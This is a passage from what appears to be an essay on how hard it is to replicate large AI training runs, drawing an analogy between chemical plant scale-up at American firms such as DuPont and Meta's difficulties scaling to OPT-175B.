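These advantages are smaller for the largest training runs. Steen describes American firms that could make a chemical in the laboratory but persistently struggled to produce it efficiently in a plant. Meta's engineers had a similar problem when they scaled up to OPT-175B. Full-scale attempts are too expensive for a team to learn by failing hundreds of times. A delay of six to nine years still seems unlikely, given how quickly well-funded laboratories have matched closed models, but those laboratories already employ people who have trained large models. A developer without such staff would probably have to hire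 some, as DuPont did, even if it had the full recipe.
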